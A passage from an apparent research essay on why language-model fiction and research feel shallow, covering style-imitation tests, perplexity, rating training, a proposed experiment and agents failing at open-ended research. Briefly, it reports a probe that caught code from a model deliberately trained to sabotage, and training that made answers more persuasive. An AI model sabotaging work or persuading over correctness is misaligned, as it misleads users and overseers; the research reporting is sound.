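Testing only the first kind of prompt would have suggested that these models couldn't imitate a style at all. The last row probably overstates their skill, because a continuation stays on the essay's topic and the program may partly respond to topic. When Jemama and Kumar gave the program two separate passages from the same real essay, it attributed them to one author 97.5% of the time. It matched some models' continuations to the author more often than that.

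Even successful imitations were more predictable than human writing. The human essays had an average perplexity of 29.5 and the imitations 15.2, a difference of roughly one bit of surprise per token. Better imitation did not reliably close this gap. A model can apparently copy an author's habits and still choose more predictable words, although predictable wording doesn't rule out a surprising idea.

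### Why the writing may be thin

A model may write a shallow story because it can't detect depth, because its training taught it to write for raters, or because nobody asked it for anything better. These explanations make different predictions.

If a model writes shallow texts because it can't detect depth, it should also fail to detect depth as a reader. The best model found plot holes in very short stories as well as students did, so this explanation is more convincing for novels. Wen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about it. They used a probing method that had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On their own model's convincing errors, the method did no better than chance. The model may not have detected that its answers were wrong, or the method may only pick up signs of deliberate sabotage,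 which these errors lacked.

If training on ratings makes a model's writing shallow, the same model should write differently before and after that training. Wen and colleagues made this comparison and found that the answers became more persuasive but not less correct, so the training seems to have added skill at persuasion without removing much else. For fiction, comparing R1 with V3 is less useful than it looks, because it tests the effect of training in reasoning. A better comparison would use stories by a base model that was never trained on ratings.

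If models' writing lacks depth because nobody asked for it, a better prompt should help. The imitation experiments show that a prompt can matter a lot, but copying habits from two paragraphs is much easier than inventing a good plot. This explanation also fits badly with R1, because nostalgebraist thought its problem was partly that it tried too hard. More reasoning did not help much in the study of psychological depth either. GPT-5 wrote about one and a half times as much reasoning at high effort, but its share of the readers' votes rose by only 2.9 percentage points, which the study could not distinguish from chance.

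One experiment could test all three explanations. Researchers could ask a model for stories before and after its training on ratings, using either a plain prompt or one that demands an ending that depends on the opening. They could then show the model pairs of stories, one intact and one missing a crucial scene, and ask which is better. If the model wrote deeper stories before the training, the ratings would be a likely cause. If the demanding prompt led to deeper stories, the others were shallow because nobody had asked for depth. If the model couldn't pick the intact story, it probably couldn't detect what was missing. If it always picked the intact story but still wrote thin ones whatever the prompt, none of the three explanations would be enough, and the model might be able to recognise a good plot but not invent one.

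### Research papers

Research requires some of the same abilities as fiction, because the question, the experiment and the conclusion have to fit together. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome.

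These agents were asked for research, so the request doesn't explain their failure. Engineering gives an agent constant feedback, since a program that doesn't run produces an error message. But an experiment can run without errors and still not answer the question, and noticing this requires relating the result to the purpose of the whole project. This may be why the agents got so far with the engineering and failed at the research. With only two questions, though, the failures could easily reflect the particular topics, and researchers may be unusually hard to please when someone else answers a question they have worked on.
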